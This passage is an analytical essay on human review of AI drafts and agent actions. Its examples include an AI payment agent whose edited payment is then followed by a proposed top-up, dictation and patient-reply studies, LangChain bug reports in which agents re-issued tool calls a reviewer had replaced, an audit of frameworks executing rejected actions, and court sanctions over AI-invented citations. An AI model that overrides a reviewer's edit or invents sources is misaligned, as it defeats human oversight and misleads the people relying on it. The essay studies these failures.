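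In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated at two American health-care organisations in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. At least one clinically significant error was present in 138 notes (63.6%) after the first step, in 32 (14.7%) after the transcriptionist's work, and in 17 (7.8%) after the doctor's. The number of notes with such an error fell by 121, and 106 of that reduction came before the doctor reviewed the text.

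The doctors' review was still useful, since it roughly halved the number of seriously flawed notes. But the clerk is more like the doctors than the transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text. Zhou and colleagues also found signs that some doctors barely read what they signed. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks around it for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A wrong digit is harder to spot than these marks, so a reviewer who reads this carelessly can easily miss one.

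### What doctors keep in replies to patients

Some American health systems also use AI to draft replies to patients' written questions. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts. In the live deployments that reported a rate, staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafts, and in one deployment they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. Staff had reason to be careful, because in a simulation with invented questions from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

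A low rate of use doesn't prove that anyone read and rejected the unused drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a deployment in New York where 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

In a University of California, San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) examined 10,679 replies by 122 doctors, 52 of whom gained access to AI drafts during the study. With access, doctors spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Writing time did not change significantly. The extra reading time is consistent with checking, but merely skimming a second text would also have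 added time.

One published example shows how much an edit can reveal. A patient wrote about a prescription, and the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose in stock. The AI draft offered to prescribe that dose but recommended an appointment first. The doctor deleted the offer, expressed concern about the strength of the dose, and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. The draft also promised to check whether the patient needed more lab tests. The doctor instead wrote that they had reviewed the records and thought no tests were necessary.

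These changes are strong evidence that the doctor took care over the dose and the tests, because they added information and judgements that were not in the draft. They are weaker evidence that the doctor checked the sentences left unchanged, such as the one saying that the patient had tolerated the drug well. The doctor may have confirmed this in the patient's message or kept it because it sounded friendly.

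In another example, a patient asked about a painful elbow. The draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination instead. The doctor kept only the draft's opening sentence, about the patient's knee. When a reviewer replaces nearly everything, few of the machine's errors can remain, so what the reviewer checked in the part they kept matters much less.

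Both replies ended with a statement that the doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. The software added this statement by default, and in the elbow example it was in the draft before the doctor changed a word, so it is not evidence that the doctor reviewed the message.

### Errors that survive an edit

A study of video descriptions comes closer to the clerk's situation, because the researchers could compare the edited text with the facts. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, asked 30 beginners to write narration for short videos so that blind people could follow them. Each wrote one description from scratch and edited four AI drafts. Two drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and two from a system that followed professional guidelines.

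On a score that combined wording, timing and delivery, the participants kept 93% of the better drafts and 67% of the weaker ones. Since the same people edited both kinds, differences in diligence between editors can't explain the gap. This suggests that a low editing rate may reflect a good draft, and that comparing two reviewers' rates is unfair unless their drafts are about equally good.

The participants also corrected some errors but left others nearby unchanged. In a paper-folding video, editors corrected a draft that described a horizontal fold as diagonal, but only one of 13 corrected an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft placed a circle around the centre of a neuron when it was around the centre of one section, and only two of 15 editors changed that sentence. Like the fraudster's account number, the errors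 that most editors left looked plausible. Editors could have found them by watching the video closely, so access to the right information was not enough to ensure that they corrected the draft.

Editing could also introduce an error. One draft described fritters with "chili sauce", and a participant changed this to "ketchup". The video showed only a red sauce, but the AI had taken "chili sauce" from the video's written description on YouTube, which the editing screen did not display. The participant therefore replaced a sourced detail with a guess. Similarly, if a supplier had changed banks but a clerk's screen did not show the letter announcing it, she might change the new account number back to the old one.

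These were beginners working on an unfamiliar task, and an experienced clerk should be better at checking invoices. But the question marks in the signed medical notes suggest that experience doesn't remove the problem.

### Anchoring, automation bias and omissions

Anchoring is the tendency for a first figure or wording to pull later judgements towards it. An editor who starts from a draft may change it only as far as some obvious problem requires. In a clip from the film *Tangled*, for example, one of Do and colleagues' participants noticed that the draft had left out a character who was hiding, and added a sentence about her. The character was Rapunzel, but the new sentence called her "the woman", as the draft had elsewhere. A single case can't prove that the draft caused this choice of words, but it illustrates how a machine's draft can influence even a sentence that a person adds.

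Automation bias affects whether a person looks for problems at all. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error that can result: accepting something false that the machine produced, and failing to notice a problem that the machine missed. The clerk made the first kind of error if she kept the account number because she trusted the agent. If she ran out of time, the result was the same, but the cause was her workload. Her edit to the sum doesn't show which happened.

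The same researchers asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit summaries of scientific papers, written either by the papers' authors or by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants who didn't know the source changed an average of 245 characters in the AI summaries and 310 in the human ones. They also found the AI summaries more readable, and the more readable they found a text, the less they edited it. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI summaries more. Among participants who were told the source, the difference between AI and human summaries was not statistically significant.

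The participants who edited the AI text more lightly didn't know that a machine had written it, so this is not quite automation bias. They seem to have trusted fluent writing. The lighter editing did no measurable harm, since reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI summaries and 73% of the human ones. However, the reviewers judged how well each summary presented the research, and the researchers had not planted false claims for the editors to find. The result is still relevant to agents because a proposed payment always looks tidy, even when the account number belongs to a fraudster.

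Omissions are harder to find than false statements because, as O'Kane and colleagues explain, the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent. They cite estimates that AI scribes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts and invented 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. The inventions were more often dangerous, with 44% classed as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

Do and colleagues' study contains a small test of this. A cooking video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both AI drafts left it out. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote their description from scratch included it, compared with five of the eight who edited the better draft and one of the six who edited the weaker draft. The weaker drafts needed far more correction, and fixing their visible faults may have used up the editors' attention. The groups are too small to be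 conclusive, but the people who had the most to edit were the most likely to miss the omission, which is a reason not to treat heavy editing as proof of a thorough check.

The clerk could face the same problem. Suppose the supplier had issued a 2,000-euro credit note for damaged goods, and the agent left it out. The corrected sum of 44,000 euros would match the invoice, and she would discover the overpayment only if she thought to look for credit notes. Comparing the proposal with the final action wouldn't help an investigator either, because the missing deduction is in neither the part she changed nor the part she kept.

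### Whether edits improve results

Sales forecasting is a better test of whether edits help, because each forecast can eventually be compared with actual sales. In many companies, software predicts the demand for each product and employees then adjust the prediction. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it.

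Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that employees adjusted an average of 75% of the forecasts. Some changes were so small that they looked like a "calling card", a way for forecasters to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the early forecasts, then get tired and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. Excluding one retailer, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, although over a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction.

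Fildes and Goodwin think the large adjustments did better because making one takes courage. Senior managers may question a large adjustment that turns out wrong, so forecasters usually make one only when they have reliable information about a coming event. They can make tiny adjustments without such information. If payment clerks behave similarly, some of their small edits may show only that they wanted to make a change of their own.

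Size alone doesn't separate good edits from bad ones, though. The clerk changed only one digit, but an invoice for 44,000 euros gave her a specific reason to. That makes her correction more like the forecasters' large adjustments than their small ones. Such reasons can easily go unrecorded. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for each adjustment, but none of the four companies they observed did this effectively.

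The retailer's case shows why the reason for an edit matters. When its forecasters adjusted a forecast upward, they were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is higher than the most likely sales. Judged as sales forecasts, the upward adjustments looked disastrous, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. An investigator could similarly misjudge a clerk who paid less than the invoice total because part of the bill was in dispute.

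Later research is less favourable to human adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and the forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. So it isn't safe to assume that a person's edit adds knowledge the machine lacks, even when they are free to add it.

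Being able to edit can also improve results by making people more willing to use a good algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) ran three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the rules severely restricted their changes.

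For a company with a reliable agent, this is a reason to let reviewers edit. But it also means a slight edit may show that the reviewer was willing to accept the proposal more than that she checked it carefully. A clerk who can correct the sum may feel more comfortable releasing a payment she would otherwise have sent back. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this with fraudulent or dangerous proposals, where greater willingness to accept could do harm.

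### What the amount of editing can prove

An invented example can help estimate how much the clerk's edit proves. Suppose 100 clerks with different checking habits each receive the proposal with the wrong sum and the fraudster's account number. The screen shows the supplier's real number beside the false one.

| Clerk's habit | Number of clerks | Corrects the sum? | Notices the wrong account number? |
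|---|---|---|---|
| Checks both fields | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Checks only the sum | 40 | Yes | No |
| Approves without reading | 20 | No | No |

A clerk chosen at random has a 40% chance of being one who checks both fields. If she corrected the sum, she isn't one of the 20 who read nothing, and 40 of the remaining 80 check both fields. Her edit therefore raises the probability to 50%, which makes it weak evidence of a thorough check.

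The error she left in place is far more informative than the one she corrected. Anyone who compared the two account numbers would have seen that they differed and stopped the payment. If she corrected the sum and still released the money, she was almost certainly one of the 40 who checked only the sum.

Suppose instead that the fraudster had altered the supplier record so that the two numbers matched. Clerks who check both fields would then have released the payment too, so the probability that she checked the account number stays at 50%. Her edit and the company's loss are the same in both cases, but the loss is evidence that she didn't check only in the first. An investigator therefore needs to establish what she would have seen if she had looked, which the number of characters she changed does not show.

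When the proposal is entirely correct, all 100 clerks release it unchanged, whether or not they read it. For the same reason, Taylor and colleagues' figures don't show that the doctors failed to read the 14.9% of notes they left unedited.

Edits are more informative when tracked over many actions. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or not at all, since these could be an early sign that doctors are becoming less vigilant. A company could track its clerks' edits in the same way, but it would have to rule out other explanations, such as an update that made the agent more accurate. It should also avoid rewarding clerks for making more edits, which would encourage them to make changes just to show they had reviewed the action, as the forecasters did.

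The employer could measure the clerk's care more directly by placing known errors among the real invoices. If she caught 19 of 20 false account numbers that were visible on her screen, she could credibly claim that she normally compares the numbers, although she might still have skipped the check on the day of the fraud. If she caught all the wrong sums but only two of the false account numbers, her correction of the sum would be no reason to believe that she had checked the account.

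## Whether an edit controls what the agent does next

Even a clerk who checked every field can fairly answer for the result only if the software makes the payment as she edited it and the agent doesn't then undo her correction. In the variation where the agent goes on to propose the "missing" 4,000 euros, her edit takes effect but doesn't last. In other cases, the software never applies the reviewer's decision. The people who can prevent these failures differ from case to case and often don't include the clerk.

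### From the edit to the agent's next step

In LangChain's framework, an edited payment goes through five steps:

1. The model generates a tool call to pay the supplier 48,000 euros.
2. Before the call runs, the review component pauses the agent and saves its state, including the conversation so far and the waiting call.
3. The clerk changes the sum, and her screen sends back a complete replacement call. It contains the tool's name and every argument, including the account number she left alone.
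4. The software reloads the saved state and runs the replacement call.
5. The payment tool's result goes back to the model, which generates either another tool call or a closing message.

The edit fully determines what runs in step 4. It has much less influence in step 5, because the model generates its next step from the whole conversation. That conversation still contains the instruction to pay the invoice, and perhaps the document where the agent found the figure of 48,000 euros.

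### The email that came back

*Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision* describes a test that LangChain user lesong36 ran in November 2025 with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The agent could read emails freely but needed a reviewer's decision before sending one. The user asked it to send an email with the subject "Test" and the text "Hello". The reviewer changed the recipient, subject and text, and the simulated sending tool returned a confirmation that the edited email had been sent. The model then generated a new call to send the original email. That call also needed review, so the reviewer had to reject an email they thought they had already replaced.

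According to lesong36, the model compared the user's request with the tool's result and treated the request as unfulfilled. This is plausible, although the log shows only the repeated call, not what led to it. In a sense the request was unfulfilled, since nobody had sent the email the user asked for, and nothing in the conversation indicated that the reviewer's version was meant to replace it.

The reviewer had tried to supply that information in a message attached to the edit. The message asked the agent to drop the original call, but it doesn't appear in the logged conversation. LangChain's current format has a field for a reason when a reviewer rejects an action, but not when they edit one. A clerk who lowers a payment therefore can't use the edit itself to tell the agent that it got the invoice total wrong.

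In *when using human-in-the-loop*, a second user, hopegood, reported the same behaviour from an agent asked about the weather in Fuzhou and the sum of five and five. The two bug reports show that the failure happens, but not how often. Both concern 2025 versions of the framework, and newer models may be less prone to it.

### Telling the model about the edit

The same month, a programmer, zhangzhefang-github (2025), proposed adding notes to the conversation before and after an edited call. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, still tried to repeat the original call. The programmer kept strengthening the wording, eventually telling the model that the task was complete and that it must not run the tool again. A LangChain maintainer called this "a super tricky problem", was wary of over-engineering the prompts, and promised to discuss it with the team. The published discussion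 contains no decision to adopt the proposal.

By default, LangChain's current software puts a notice before the result of an edited call. The notice tells the model that a human reviewer intentionally replaced the call, lists the arguments that ran, and adds, "Do not re-issue your original call." The deployer can reword or remove it. The manual still advises reviewers to edit "conservatively", because a significant change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool again or do something unexpected.

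This notice fits the email case, where the model repeated the original call, better than the payment case. A further payment of 4,000 euros isn't the original call, so an agent could follow the notice and still propose it. The model would learn from the notice that a payment of 44,000 euros had replaced one of 48,000, but not whether the clerk had corrected a mistake or decided to pay in instalments.

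The stronger notice from 2025 would discourage the second payment, but it would be false if the clerk intended to pay in instalments. An agent that followed it might never propose paying the rest. Either notice would work better if it included the clerk's reason for the edit.

The advice to edit conservatively is also awkward for a reviewer who finds several errors. If a payment's sum, date and account number are all wrong, she shouldn't leave one uncorrected to keep her edit small. It is safer to reject the payment and explain why.

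In Anthropic's kit for building agents, when a reviewer approves a call with changes, Claude receives the tool's result but isn't told that anyone changed the call. This suits quiet adjustments, such as moving an agent's files into a restricted folder. But if a reviewer reduces a payment from 48,000 euros to 44,000, what the agent does next depends on what the tool reports. If the result is "44,000 euros paid", the agent has to deal with an unexplained shortfall. If it is only "payment sent", the agent may email the supplier that 48,000 euros are on the way.

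Claude receives the reason when a reviewer blocks a call, so the clerk could reject the payment with the message that the invoice is for 44,000 euros, then review the agent's new proposal. She would have to do a second review, but the conversation would then contain the correct total and the reason for it.

An edit can also last longer than the reviewer intended. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review tool that can save people's corrections to an agent's memory for future sessions. A saved note that this supplier's invoices are easy to misread would be useful. But if the software saved the correction as "pay this supplier 44,000 euros", it could cause a wrong payment the next month. It would be hard to hold the clerk accountable for that payment if nobody told her that her edit would apply to more than one invoice.

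### Decisions that never take effect

LangChain's manual describes a case in which the reviewer's decision has no effect. The software checks whether the company's rule requires a review of the agent's call, first when the call comes up and again when the run resumes. If the rule no longer requires a review at the second check, the original call runs, even if the reviewer edited or rejected it. Suppose a company reviews only payments to new suppliers, and the agent proposes paying one 48,000 euros. While a clerk is reviewing the payment, a colleague marks the supplier as established. If the clerk then changes the amount to 44,000 euros, the software still pays 48,000.

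LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 1.4.0 of the framework to 1 September. A later update, version 1.4.6, added an optional mode that pauses separately for each tool call. According to LangChain, an edit in this mode can't switch to a different tool, and the software checks the edited arguments against the format the tool expects. That check would catch a missing account number but wouldn't detect that an account belongs to a fraudster. If a reviewer submits several decisions together and one is invalid, the other calls may run while the screen still lists them as pending, and a clerk who answers them again would pay those suppliers twice.

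In November 2026, an audit tested several frameworks for failures of this kind. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu et al., 2026) sets two requirements. An action that a person has denied must never happen, even if it is later reversed. An action that a person has approved must happen within a set number of turns, provided it is still possible and allowed. A system that did nothing would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

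The models themselves almost always followed the reviewer's decision. The researchers gave 100 online-shopping cases to each of three models (GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5), once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In one of the seven unfinished cases, GPT-6.1-Sol confused the address in a customer's profile with the one on the order. In another, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which a reviewer might well want.

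The frameworks around the models lost far more approved actions. CrewAI, another toolkit for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had recorded the approvals but didn't reschedule the approved step in workflows with certain kinds of branching. After the researchers repaired a copy of the code, all 672 actions went through. Google's Agent Development Kit dropped one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in one reply, but dropped neither when they arrived separately. If the clerk's payment were lost this way, the supplier would go unpaid even though the company's records showed her approval.

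The researchers tested 59 public workflows for n8n, a platform for automating tasks, and four of them went ahead even after the reviewer clicked "reject". Three of these sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post without checking the reviewer's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved".

The audit pairs approvals with rejections, so none of this measures edits directly. Its closest test to an edit used bank transfers in a framework called Agno. The tester approved one transfer, then sent a new instruction that withdrew it and approved a different one. In all four runs with each of the three models, the withdrawn transfer ran before the software processed the new instruction.

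A LangChain edit normally avoids this problem because it changes the waiting call itself. But a clerk who approves 48,000 euros and then types "make it 44,000" into a chat box is in the same position as the tester. Her correction is in the conversation, but the approved call is still waiting to run with the old figure.

These figures can't be used as failure rates for ordinary companies, because Deng and colleagues deliberately chose cases likely to cause trouble and the CrewAI runs repeat variations on only 42 proposed actions. No denied action was carried out, but 100 clean rejections per model are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.7%. The audit does show that a recorded decision doesn't prove that the software obeyed it.

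### What the clerk's correction was worth

Because so much can happen after a review, its value depends partly on later steps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, measured this by experiment. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, they decided at random whether to run it directly or send it to an AI reviewer, which could approve or replace it. They define the effect of one review as:

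effect = expected final result with the review − expected final result without it

Both terms assume the same history up to that point and the same rule for later reviews. In a simulated shop, reviews improved the agent's success with several kinds of order. In a second set of tasks, the effect varied with the agent and the skill involved, and the researchers conclude that a review can also harm the result. Their reviewer was not a person, so the results don't show how well clerks edit, though the definition still applies to the clerk.

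If she approves the agent's 48,000 euros, the company overpays by 4,000. If she corrects the sum and somebody stops the second payment, the company overpays nothing, so her edit saves 4,000 euros. If the second payment goes out without a review, her edit saves nothing. Suppose the agent proposes the second payment a quarter of the time (an invented figure) and nobody reviews it. Her edit then saves an average of:

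4,000 × (1 − 0.25) = 3,000 euros

Her work is equally good in all these cases, so the final loss is a poor measure of how well she reviewed the payment.

### Who controlled the second payment

The table gives four ways in which the company could lose the 4,000 euros after a correct edit.

| What happens | Did the clerk control the second payment? | Who else could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
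| The agent proposes 4,000 euros and she releases it | Yes, if her screen shows that the invoice is already paid | Whoever designed the screen |
| The payment is below the 5,000-euro threshold and goes out without review | No | Her employer, which set the threshold |
| She rejects it, but the workflow pays anyway | No | Whoever built the workflow, and her employer if it never tested a rejection |
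| She approves it, then withdraws it in a chat message that the software processes too late | Only until she approved it | The framework's makers, and her employer if it told staff to make corrections by chat |

When the second payment does reach the clerk, releasing it is a new decision that she must answer for separately from her edit. She may still deserve little blame, because a request for 4,000 euros looks ordinary on its own. It may also arrive hours later or go to a colleague who doesn't know about the first payment.

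It is harder to divide responsibility between her employer and the agent's developer. If the agent proposed the second payment because nothing in the conversation showed that the lower sum was deliberate, the developer may have removed the notice about edited calls, a safeguard that the framework provides by default. If the notice was in place, the developer can say that it used the standard safeguard. But LangChain's manual warns that a model may run a tool again after an edit, so neither the developer nor an employer that built its own agent could call the second payment unforeseeable.

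Both could also have used a safeguard that doesn't depend on how a model responds to a notice. The payment system could add up everything paid against an invoice and block any payment that would exceed the invoice total, which would have stopped the 4,000 euros with or without a reviewer. Catching a workflow that ignores rejections takes even less work. Rejecting one trial action in each of the four n8n workflows before launch, and checking what the workflow did next, would have exposed the fault.

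## How courts and jurors have assigned blame

Courts don't yet appear to have decided a case like the clerk's, in which a reviewer edited an AI agent's proposed action and released it. The closest cases concern legal documents that one person drafted with AI and others edited, signed or filed. Many of these documents cited court decisions that don't exist or quoted sentences that no judge had written. Like the fraudster's account number, a false citation looks normal, but anyone who looks it up will find the problem.

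### A brief corrected in two places

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, Jacquelyn Lacey's lawyers sought documents that the insurer was withholding as confidential legal communications. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over documents, asked for a short brief on the question. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his account of what followed.

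One of Lacey's lawyers, at the firm Ellis George, used several AI tools to produce an outline. He sent it to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them how he had made it, and they didn't ask. They worked the material into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions didn't exist.

Wilner couldn't find one of the decisions or the text of a long quotation from another, so he emailed the lawyers at about four in the afternoon. By about six they had filed a corrected brief. They had removed both items he flagged but left in about half a dozen other errors from the AI outline. They replaced the invented quotation with a real sentence from the same decision, but gave the wrong page. They replaced the invented decision with a real one from Arizona, even though the sentence it was meant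 to support was about what California courts think. An associate thanked Wilner for catching the errors but didn't mention AI.

The lawyers did much the same as the clerk, who corrected the error she saw and released the rest. Wilner thought the corrected brief was perhaps their worst failing, worse than not disclosing the use of AI or not checking the original, because by then they knew some of the research was unreliable and had a chance to check all of it. His reasoning supports the argument that a reviewer who finds one error should look harder for others. But the lawyers had a stronger warning than the clerk, since Wilner himself had told them he couldn't find their sources. He also objected to how they explained the correction, which made a research failure look like a mistake in preparing the document.

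Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100: $26,100 for his own fees for dealing with the problem, which State Farm had advanced, and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not divide the sum between the firm that drafted the outline and the firm that put it in the brief, so State Farm could collect all of it from either. He penalised none of the individual lawyers, because he considered the affair a "collective debacle" and their apologies sincere. This was the opposite of the result in *Pavelic*, where the Supreme Court had allowed a penalty against the signer but not against his firm.

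Lacey herself owed nothing, and Wilner wrote that she was "clearly not at fault". Her lawyers' mistake still harmed her, because Wilner disregarded the brief and refused her request for the documents.

Repeated bad corrections can lead a judge to end a client's case. According to Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026), a federal judge in New York did so after a lawyer kept answering requests to correct his filings with documents that contained more fake citations.

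### Claims that somebody filed the wrong draft

A reviewer may say that she corrected the document but somebody released an earlier version. If so, the fault lies in a later step, not in her review, as when software makes a payment that a clerk rejected. *Coomer v. Lindell* shows how a court can test such a claim.

Eric Coomer, a former employee of a voting machine maker, sued the businessman Michael Lindell and two companies for defamation. A defence brief contained nearly 30 defective citations. The lead defence lawyer, Christopher Kachouroff, told the judge, Nina Wang, that he had drafted the brief himself and then "ran it through AI". He had left his colleague Jennifer DeMaster to check the citations. The two lawyers later said they had prepared a corrected version but filed an older draft by mistake.

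Wang (2025), in *Coomer v. Lindell*, compared this story with the lawyers' emails, file names and saved drafts. The day before the filing, DeMaster had sent Kachouroff a version labelled "final revisions", with largely the same text and errors as the filed brief. The supposedly correct version was not in any of their emails from that time, and its list of changes dated the work to 24 and 25 April, two months after the filing and just after Wang had demanded an explanation.

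The "correct" version also had errors. Its heading named the court as the "District of Cite District", and it contained two errors that Wang had not mentioned when she questioned Kachouroff. Someone correcting the brief after the hearing could easily have missed those two, although some errors she had mentioned were still there. Wang did not accept the lawyers' account. She fined Kachouroff and his firm $3,000 jointly and DeMaster another $3,000, but did not fine the clients because Kachouroff hadn't told them he used AI tools.

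Two federal judges gave a similar explanation for errors in their own rulings, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). Senator Charles Grassley had asked both whether AI had caused the errors. Judge Wingate (2025), in Mississippi, replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order, and that his chambers had issued an early draft without the usual review. Judge Neals (2025), in New Jersey, wrote that a student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and that his chambers had released an unreviewed draft by mistake. According to Grassley (2025), lawyers in the New Jersey case had complained of misstated outcomes in earlier cases and of quotations that their clients denied saying.

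Both judges treated the release as the main mistake, which fits the argument that a draft harms nobody until someone releases it. Wingate blamed a "lapse in human oversight" and Neals blamed "human error". Both said they had dealt with the assistants' conduct but didn't say how. The judges had to explain themselves, but neither letter mentions a penalty for the judge, so they were answerable without being liable. Their explanations may well be true, but the letters don't include the kind of drafts and emails that let Wang check the lawyers' story.

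As a remedy, Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final version. This would also suit a payments department. The printouts show the reviewer the evidence, much as a better screen would show a payments clerk the account number on file.

### The drafter, the editor and the signers

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas made the clearest attempt to separate these roles. Five lawyers in the patent case had signed two briefs containing false citations. Judge Julie Robinson found that all five had broken Rule 11, because each signature certified a reasonable inquiry into the law and none of them had checked the citations. She set each lawyer's penalty according to that lawyer's fault.

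| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced co-counsel | Found the false citations with ChatGPT, didn't check them and didn't tell his colleagues | $5,000 |
| Two senior lawyers at another firm | Signed without reading | $3,000 each |
| Local lawyer | Read the briefs, didn't check the citations, signed and filed | $1,000 |
| Junior lawyer | Made minor edits to the AI-assisted draft and signed | None |

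The junior lawyer's situation was the most like the clerk's. He had added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical corrections to the draft, but hadn't changed the false citations. Robinson held that he should have looked into the law before signing, so his edits were no defence. But his superiors hadn't asked him to review the substance, and the drafter had 30 years' experience. She called his position "untenable" and gave him only the public reprimand that all five received.

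This is very close to the control view. The two senior lawyers paid $3,000 each although they had contributed nothing to the text, and the junior lawyer's edits did not add to his penalty. The clerk could make a similar argument if her employer had told her to check only the sums. Her case would be weaker if checking bank details was part of her job. Unlike the junior lawyer, she also made the final decision to release.

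In *Lexos*, the local lawyer filed the briefs but paid less than the two senior lawyers, who never read them. Robinson gave him credit for admitting his duty, for his firm's new checking rules, and for voluntarily giving up local-counsel work for a year. The senior lawyers had shown no remorse. The difference between $1,000 and $3,000 therefore reflects what the lawyers did afterwards as well as how carefully they had reviewed the briefs.

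She also held an earlier edit against the local lawyer. He had once corrected an incomplete citation in a colleague's draft before filing it, so he knew such drafts could contain mistakes. An employer could likewise cite the clerk's past corrections as evidence that she knew the agent could make mistakes.

Other courts have also set different penalties for different people in the same case. Robinson cites *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, where the drafter paid $3,000 and the other signers $1,000 each. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, the drafter paid $3,000, a lawyer on the case who hadn't signed paid $2,000, and a signer who hadn't reviewed the document paid $1,000. A lawyer can therefore be penalized without signing, and in *Mattox* the person who signed paid the least.

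Rule 11 limits a penalty to what will deter the lawyer and others from doing the same again, so a $5,000 fine doesn't mean that a lawyer was five times as responsible as one fined $1,000. Judges can use the rule to penalize only lawyers, law firms and the parties to a case, not the company that made the AI tool. These cases therefore can't show how a court would divide the clerk's 44,000 euros between her employer and the agent's developer.

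A case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania comes closer to Elish's worry about blame falling on the wrong person. A new lawyer had drafted a document with AI, and the senior lawyer who supervised the work dismissed the new lawyer before the court ruled. The judge found violations by the senior lawyer, who hadn't read the cited cases, and by the local lawyer she had asked to sign and file the document. The judge also remarked that the senior lawyer hadn't explained why she had treated the mistake as a reason for dismissal and not as a lesson.

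### Whether it matters which words the AI wrote

The drafter in *Lexos* argued that he had written about 95% of the brief on which he had mainly used ChatGPT. Robinson was unimpressed. The drafter's own text was either general or cited no authority, while ChatGPT had supplied every citation specific to the disputed point, and all of them were defective. Without them, little supported his argument. Even if the 95% figure had been right, it would have been a poor measure of the AI's contribution, for the same reason that a count of changed digits is a poor measure of the clerk's.

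Some courts assign blame without trying to establish what the AI wrote. After the trial in *Coomer v. Lindell*, Kachouroff filed another brief that presented a trial court's decision as one by a court of appeals. The Gazette (2026) reports that Wang recalled Kachouroff's earlier excuse about the wrong draft and refused to overlook the repeated error merely because the trial was over. Kachouroff said he had checked the citations and had used no generative AI except Westlaw's legal research service. Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* reproduces much of Wang's ruling, in which she doubted his explanation but thought it made no difference, because an experienced lawyer should have noticed the error whoever had made it. This time she fined him $5,000.

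A California appeals court reasoned similarly when it fined a lawyer $7,500 over invented quotations. The judges held him responsible for the content of the brief he signed, whether or not he had used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025).

This approach lets a court decide whether a signer did their duty without tracing each sentence to its author. It works less well for dividing a loss among several people. Robinson needed to know who had used ChatGPT, and who knew about it, before she could set five different penalties.

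The amount of AI text doesn't predict the penalty either. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) describes a lawyer whom a federal appeals court fined $2,500 after she relied on AI for "a substantial portion, if not all" of a brief and didn't verify it. Kachouroff paid twice as much for misdescribing a single decision after an earlier warning.

### Doctors who accept or reject advice

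Judges impose these fines on professionals who know that signing a document commits them to checking it. Jurors may view a person's reliance on a machine differently, and researchers have tested this with hypothetical malpractice cases.

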